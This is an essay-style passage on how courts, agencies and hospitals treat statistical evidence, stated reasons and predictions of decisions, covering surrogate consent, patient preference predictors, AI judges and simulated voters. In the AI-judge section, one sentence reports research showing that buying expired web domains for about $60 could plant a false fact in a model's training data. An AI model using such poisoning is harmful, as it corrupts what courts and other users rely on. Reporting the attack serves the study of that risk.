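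They defend the legal distinction by its effect on incentives, extending Chris Sanchirico's argument about evidence of a defendant's character. Suppose John is deciding whether to buy a $20 ticket, and the penalty for gatecrashing is $200. If the court relies on a camera that identifies 70 percent of gatecrashers and wrongly identifies 5 percent of payers, gatecrashing costs him $140 on average and paying costs him $30. If the court instead relies on the fact that nearly everyone else is gatecrashing, he will owe $200 whatever he does, so buying a ticket only adds $20 to what he loses.

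This is also a matter of fairness. A spectator who pays can be fairly confident of avoiding the penalty if the court relies on the camera, but if it relies on the statistics, he loses his case because of what other people did, even though he has done everything the law requires.

The incentive argument works less well for the bus company. If Blue Bus had to pay for every accident in which nobody identified the bus, it would still save money by having fewer accidents, but its smaller rivals would never pay for theirs. Enoch and colleagues accept that the effects vary from case to case, and that their account gives no reason to exclude statistics where incentives don't favour doing so. They also mention evidence of motive. Few people object to courts hearing it, even though someone has a motive before deciding whether to commit a crime, much as the attendance figures are fixed before John decides.

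DNA evidence looks like a counterexample too, because its strength depends on a statistic about how rare a genetic profile is. Enoch and colleagues reply that DNA evidence is sensitive, because if the defendant had not left the sample, his profile would very probably not have matched it.

The philosopher Martin Smith has a rival account, based on whether an error would need an explanation. If the eyewitness was wrong, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a grudge. If the bus belonged to a company with 30 percent of the market, no explanation is needed, because that company's buses would sometimes be the ones involved. Smith says that evidence gives a claim *normic support* when the claim's being false despite the evidence would need an explanation.

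The two accounts differ on a witness who secretly hates Blue Bus and would have blamed it whatever she saw. A finding based on her word is not sensitive, but it may have normic support, because her grudge would explain the mistake. Smith's account fits the view that a court with no way of knowing about the grudge is justified in believing her. Enoch and colleagues object that mistakes that need explaining do as much harm as mistakes that don't, so it is unclear why a court should prefer them. This objection is strong if the account is meant to justify a legal rule, but not if it is only meant to say when a belief is justified. Another critic, Michael Pardo, thinks *safety* should matter in law, meaning roughly whether a finding could easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, doubt that safety has the value he gives it.

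None of these accounts supports ignoring statistics; they object to findings that rest on statistics alone. Suppose Blue Bus runs only 10 percent of the buses, and the witness is right 70 percent of the time whichever company's bus she sees. If she says "Blue Bus", the odds are still 27 to 7 that the bus was another company's, so she has about a 21 percent chance of being right. A court that heard her testimony but not the market share would greatly overestimate that chance.

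Courts also have a more ordinary reason to be wary of a party who offers only a statistic. An organiser who had a gate camera but produces only attendance figures may have watched the footage and found that it hurt their case. This possible selective reporting should lower the court's estimate below 99 percent. It doesn't explain the gatecrasher case itself, though, where we assume that no better evidence exists.

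### The reasons a public agency gives

A court may reject a public agency's decision because the agency gave the wrong reason for it, even if the agency had the power to make that decision. In the leading case, managers of a utility company, Federal Water Service Corporation, bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000 while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The latest plan would have converted these into shares with a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission found no fraud, but it approved the plan only on condition that the managers gave up these shares in return for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest.

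The Securities and Exchange Commission said it was applying principles courts had developed for trustees. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court found that those principles didn't forbid managers from buying their own company's shares. The Commission then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a stricter rule, since managers largely control the timing. The Court agreed that the Commission had the power to act on such grounds, but said the Commission had not done so and would be judged by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

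An appeals court treats lower courts more leniently than agencies. It upholds a correct judgment even if the judge gave a wrong reason, because sending the case back to get the same answer would be a waste. As Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, the Supreme Court also regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated. Agencies are treated differently because Congress has given them, and not the courts, the job of making certain judgments. An appeals court can correct a judge's legal errors, but it has no authority to decide how strict the Commission should be with managers.

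Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the Court was merely asking the Commission to "use more words". Later events partly supported his view. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result for new reasons, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its decision in 1947. But the Commission's members had now adopted those reasons themselves. If the Court had accepted them from the Commission's lawyers in 1943, nobody responsible for the policy would have had to decide whether they were good enough, and companies could not have relied on them in later cases.

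An agency's stated reason must also fit what it does. In *Allentown Mack Sales and Service v. National Labor Relations Board* (1998), the new owners of a truck dealership polled the staff about their union, which lost 19 to 13. The Board allowed employers to hold such polls only if they already had a reasonable doubt about the union's support, and it decided that these owners had no such doubt. Yet the union's own shop steward had told a manager that the union would lose a vote. The Supreme Court accepted the Board's policy but overturned its finding. It held that the process behind an agency's decision must be "logical and rational", and that the Board couldn't announce one standard and apply a stricter one. Otherwise, employers who followed the announced standard couldn't know that they were breaking the real one.

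In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government's stated reason made sense but didn't seem to be the real one. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. According to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), he had begun working to add the question a week after taking office, with no concern for that law, and his staff had first tried to get other agencies to request the data.

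The Court held that the citizenship question did not violate the Constitution or the Census Act. According to Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the stated reason was reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived. The Court sent the decision back by five votes to four, and the government eventually dropped the question. The majority wrote that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise" (quoted in NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*). If officials can give any respectable reason after the fact, courts and voters are examining an argument that had nothing to do with the decision.

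Justice Samuel Alito objected that judges have no authority to ask whether an official's stated reasons were his "real reasons", according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. Officials often have several reasons, some of them political, and the majority accepted that an unstated reason does not normally invalidate a decision. The ruling may also lead officials to keep fewer records of their motives. This is a serious practical weakness, since the states that sued could not have shown what had happened without the records Ross's staff left. But a court that ignored such records would be reviewing an explanation it knew to be false.

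### Beliefs and verdicts

Someone who reads about the South Boston warehouse in a newspaper should believe that it contained marijuana. Refusing to believe it would make that person's beliefs less accurate without deterring any police officers or protecting anybody's privacy. But deterrence can matter when someone has to act on a belief. A journal editor who learns that researchers got their data by deceiving patients may think the results are probably right but refuse to publish them, to discourage others from doing the same.

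Fairness to the person also limits action more than belief. A bookmaker taking bets on whether a random rodeo spectator paid should use Cohen's 50.1 percent, and would lose money by ignoring it. An employer who reads that 60 percent of applicants from some town leave within a year can take that as a starting estimate for the next applicant from there. But if the employer rejects her because of it, she can fairly object that nothing she does could change the figure.

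*Chenery* suits agencies because their decisions bind other people, who are entitled to a judgment from the officials Congress authorised to make it. It is a poor guide to private belief, since someone who first believed something for a bad reason may keep the belief after finding a good one.

An official's contrived reason may be a good argument, and a listener can assess it as one, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the official will do next. In the census case, anyone who believed Ross's stated reason would have expected him to lose interest in the question if the Justice Department turned out not to need the data. The record suggests that he would have looked for another reason instead.

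## Can an accurate prediction of a decision replace the decision?

Someone who knew Wilbur Ross well might have predicted in 2017 that he would decide to put a citizenship question on the census. The prediction would have been right, but it would not have given anyone the authority to print the question. That required a decision by Ross, because Congress had given the Commerce Secretary the job of deciding which questions the census includes.

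A prediction of a decision can be used as evidence of what someone will choose or as a substitute for the choice. A printer who expected Ross to add the question might have ordered extra paper, and for that purpose only the prediction's accuracy mattered. But putting the question on the form required the authority to settle the matter for other people. The two uses are harder to separate when the person entitled to decide can't, as often happens in hospitals.

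### How well relatives guess

When a patient is unconscious or severely confused, doctors usually turn to a relative. In many places the relative has to use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen.

To test how well relatives predict a patient's treatment choices, researchers describe imaginary illnesses to patients, ask which treatments they would want, and have the relatives guess the answers separately. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies in 2006 and discuss the results in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The studies covered 2,595 pairs, and the relatives guessed correctly about 68 percent of the time. Those the patient had chosen as decision-makers did no better than the next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in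 the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, reports a median accuracy of 71 percent and a range of 33 to 100 percent.

An accurate prediction does not always mean that the relative knows the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of people who considered an imaginary stroke. The relatives correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug in 96 percent of cases. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted it, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right slightly more often.

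Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that uses no information about the individual patient on a wider set of scenarios. It predicts that people will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 percent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and won't want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and relatives' predictions were right in 78.4 percent. Both figures are higher than 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

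Two equally accurate predictors can make different mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 20 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right about the 80 and wrong about all 20. Relatives who are right about 66 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 are also right about 80 patients in total, but they are much more likely to predict correctly for a patient with an unusual wish.

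### Statistical and personal predictors

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined rule, the *patient preference predictor*. It would use a large survey of people's characteristics and treatment wishes to estimate what a patient would want from the answers of similar people. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, list the three roles that Rid and Wendler imagined for it:

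- doctors and relatives discuss the estimate along with everything else they know;
- they follow it unless a relative objects;
- they follow it unless they have a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

The estimate could be the same number in all three roles, but it is only evidence in the first and comes close to being the decision in the last.

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues built the first working version with machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6 percent of the time and were more accurate than the people's own partners. How impressive this is depends on how evenly people were split. If 65 percent wanted resuscitation, always predicting yes would have been right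 65 percent of the time.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on a patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers, then asking it which treatment the patient would prefer. The paper gives the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Her own writing might suggest that she would want tube feeding to continue, even if survey data suggested that most young women like her would not.

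Two years later, Earp and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they take encouragement from Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people and had language models answer survey questions as each of them. The models agreed with the people about 85 percent as often as the people agreed with their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues comment that 85 percent accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve. But Park's figure is relative to how often people repeat their own answers. If they repeat 80 percent of them, the models got 68 percent right, which is what relatives managed in the 2006 review, though on different questions.

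A predictor is also hard to test on the patients who need it. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025, describes a researcher's plan to try such models on data from Harborview, a Seattle hospital. He can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. No hospital was using an AI surrogate at that time.

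### The patient's own reasons

Some critics would object to a statistical predictor even if it were accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man who has a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. Suppose 90 percent of similar men would refuse antibiotics. He might refuse because he didn't want to live without recognizing his children, but he wouldn't refuse because he had a PhD. On the strongest version of this objection, a decision made for him should rest only on reasons he would have considered himself. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares the predictor to the bare statistics that courts reject, as in the case of the rodeo spectator.

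Defenders reply that relatives do no better. A son who is wrong about his father's choices a third of the time often can't be following his father's reasons, and may be guessing from his own wishes. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. If autonomy means making one's own decision, neither a program nor a relative can supply it. If it means getting treatment that fits one's preferences, whichever predicts those preferences more accurately serves it better.

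This reply works against anyone who rejects the predictor because it ignores the patient's reasons but accepts a relative's poor guess. But relatives do more than guess. They can question the doctors, explain themselves to the rest of the family and take responsibility for the outcome. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that relatives should decide how to use it. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

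Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that the personal predictor can meet the objection by using the patient's own words. If a patient once wrote an email about not wanting to live on a ventilator, the family should read the email, along with its date and the messages around it. If the patient wrote nothing relevant, the model will rely on patterns from other people's writing but still sound like the patient. She would instead use AI to find the relevant passages and show them to the family word for word.

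Her proposal lets relatives judge for themselves whether a remark was a joke, but it makes less use of many small clues that don't settle the matter individually. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) fitted a small statistical model to 20 of each person's choices about who should receive a kidney. The model predicted the person's other choices with 82 percent accuracy, although none of the 20 was a statement of what the person would choose next. Language models given the same 20 examples hardly improved. So a model can add something to the raw evidence, but this result favours a simple model over the kind Earp and colleagues propose.

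### Choosing in advance

A patient can also decide before losing the ability, by writing an advance directive. Writing one is an act of choosing, as signing a contract is an act of agreeing. In a passage that Funer and Hempeler quote, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock called it a mistake to see a directive as just very good evidence of the patient's wishes, because directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary".

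In England and Wales, a prediction cannot replace a valid and applicable advance decision to refuse treatment. Under section 26 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, such a decision "has effect as if he had made it" at the time the question arises. If a woman has validly refused blood transfusions, her doctors must not give her one, even if a predictor gives a 95 percent chance that someone like her would accept it. Evidence about her wishes can matter in a more limited way, because her decision doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she failed to foresee circumstances that would have changed her mind.

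A prediction can become a decision without any change in wording if the person it concerns approves it. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that a predictor could fill in a draft directive for a healthy person, who would then correct and approve it. Even if she changes nothing, the draft is only a guess about what she wants until she signs it. Her signature makes it her instruction, much as the importer's signature turns a count of bottles into a declaration.

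Most patients leave no such instruction. Somebody must then decide for them, and a prediction can only inform that decision. Earp and colleagues accept this and want hospital policies to keep relatives and medical staff responsible for the decision.

### An AI judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that people should assess an AI judge by its opinions, not by how it writes them. He proposed a contest in which a panel compares opinions by human judges and by a machine without knowing which are which. If the machine's opinions are at least as persuasive as those of an average judge, he would let it do the job.

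Persuasiveness is a reasonable standard where nobody can look up the right answer, and people apply it to human judges' opinions too. But a persuasive opinion can leave out whatever counts against the ruling, as the hired arguer's case for box B did. To notice such omissions, the panel would also need to see the evidence and both sides' arguments.

Courts also provide more than opinions. At a hearing, a tenant facing eviction can explain that the landlord refused to take the rent, which might not be in the file. A written reason lets a higher court correct a mistake, but only if it was the real reason, which is why courts hold agencies to the reasons they gave. And a judge is a person who signs the ruling and can be removed from office for misconduct. An AI judge could hear the tenant and write reasons, so the first two points are mainly objections to deciding cases from a file without explanation.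 It is much less clear how a program could be held accountable for a ruling.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared a language model, GPT-4o, with 31 US federal judges who had taken part in an earlier experiment. Each decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. The opposite was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions but could not get it to imitate the judges.

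So the model failed to predict these judges' decisions, but that doesn't settle whether it judged worse. People who think judges should apply the law strictly will prefer the model, while those who think judges rightly soften the law in hard cases will prefer the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a post under Posner and Saran's names, takes the second view and concludes that AI should support human judgment, not replace it. According to an authors' note, Claude wrote the post, so it is weaker evidence of what the two law professors think, though readers can still assess its argument.

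In a later experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) measured the sentences chosen by several language models against the average of the judges' sentences. Every model's sentences were closer to that average than the judges' own were. The researchers took this to suggest that models can sentence more accurately than judges.

That conclusion is too strong, because the measure favors predictions close to the judges' average. Suppose five judges give the same offender 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months. Their sentences differ from the 24-month average by a mean of 7.2 months, while a model that predicts 28 months is off by only 4. If judges as a group sentence too harshly, the model does too. The result is better evidence of consistency, which matters to an offender who might get one year from one judge and three from another.

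Judges have so far used language models more as sources of evidence than as replacements for their own decisions. In a 2024 insurance case, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" in ordinary English, then wrote about the answer in a separate opinion. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, dispute the hope that such evidence can make rulings more objective, because a judge still has to choose the model and the question. Speakers on a panel reported by Harvard Law School agreed that judges should not hand their decisions to a model. One cited research by Google scientists in which $60 worth of expired web domains was enough to plant a false fact in a model's training data. A fact planted this way could affect every court that relied on the model.

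### Simulated voters

A wife may know with near certainty how her husband would vote, but if he loses capacity, section 29 of the Mental Capacity Act prevents her from voting on his behalf. The same Act allows other people to make many other decisions for him. The difference makes sense because somebody has to decide whether doctors treat him, whereas an election can go ahead without his vote.

Researchers now use language models to simulate survey respondents, including voters. Park and colleagues' results are among the more encouraging for predicting individuals, but they depended on a long interview with each person, much as Centaur's depended on seeing each person's earlier choices. Averages are easier to predict. According to Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, earlier work suggests that models can predict average patient choices with about 70 percent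 accuracy, but it remains unclear how well they predict individual ones. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that the random variation in models' answers did not resemble the differences between people, which is a problem for anyone who questions one model many times and treats the answers as a sample of the public.

A simulation can predict the correct vote total even if it is wrong about most voters. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people support candidate A and 480 support B. A simulation that assigns 480 of A's supporters to B, and all of B's supporters to A, still predicts 520 votes to 480, although it is wrong about 960 people. The total is enough for a newspaper that wants to know who will win, but a party deciding whom to visit needs correct predictions about individuals.

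### If the predictions were always right

Perfect accuracy would remove many objections to these systems. Nobody would have to worry about biased data, planted facts or patients with unusual wishes.

Even with a perfectly accurate predictor, someone must decide what it should predict. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might refuse an injection that fits everything else she cares about. An accurate predictor of her choice would predict that refusal. Earp and colleagues agree with one of their critics that the predictor should target her deeper values instead. But someone then has to decide which of her wishes count as deep, and that is a moral judgment that accuracy can't settle.

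Some patients also care who decides. A man might want his wife to choose his treatment even though he knows she will sometimes be wrong. A predictor might detect this wish, but doctors could respect it only by asking her.

An accurate prediction also doesn't remove the need for permission, though that need is stronger in some cases than in others. A surgeon who knows for certain that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because her consent gives the surgeon a right to operate that the prediction does not. The objection to relying on a prediction is much weaker when the patient is unconscious and left no directive, because nobody can ask her and a relative's decision isn't her consent either. A relative who ignored a perfect prediction of what she would want would need a very good reason.

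Accuracy can be a reason to give a system authority to decide, but the system has no authority until someone grants it. In 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator to review its work. Any power it has over the two sides comes from their agreement to use it. A legislature could in principle give an AI judge similar power over people who had not agreed, but would then have to specify who is responsible for the AI's rulings.

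Even a perfect forecast of an election would not elect anyone. Candidates take office because people voted for them, and until the polls close, voters are free to act differently from the forecast. An election also produces ballots, which the losing side can ask to have recounted. If a country replaced its elections with a forecast that had always been right, nobody could check whether it was still right without holding an election.
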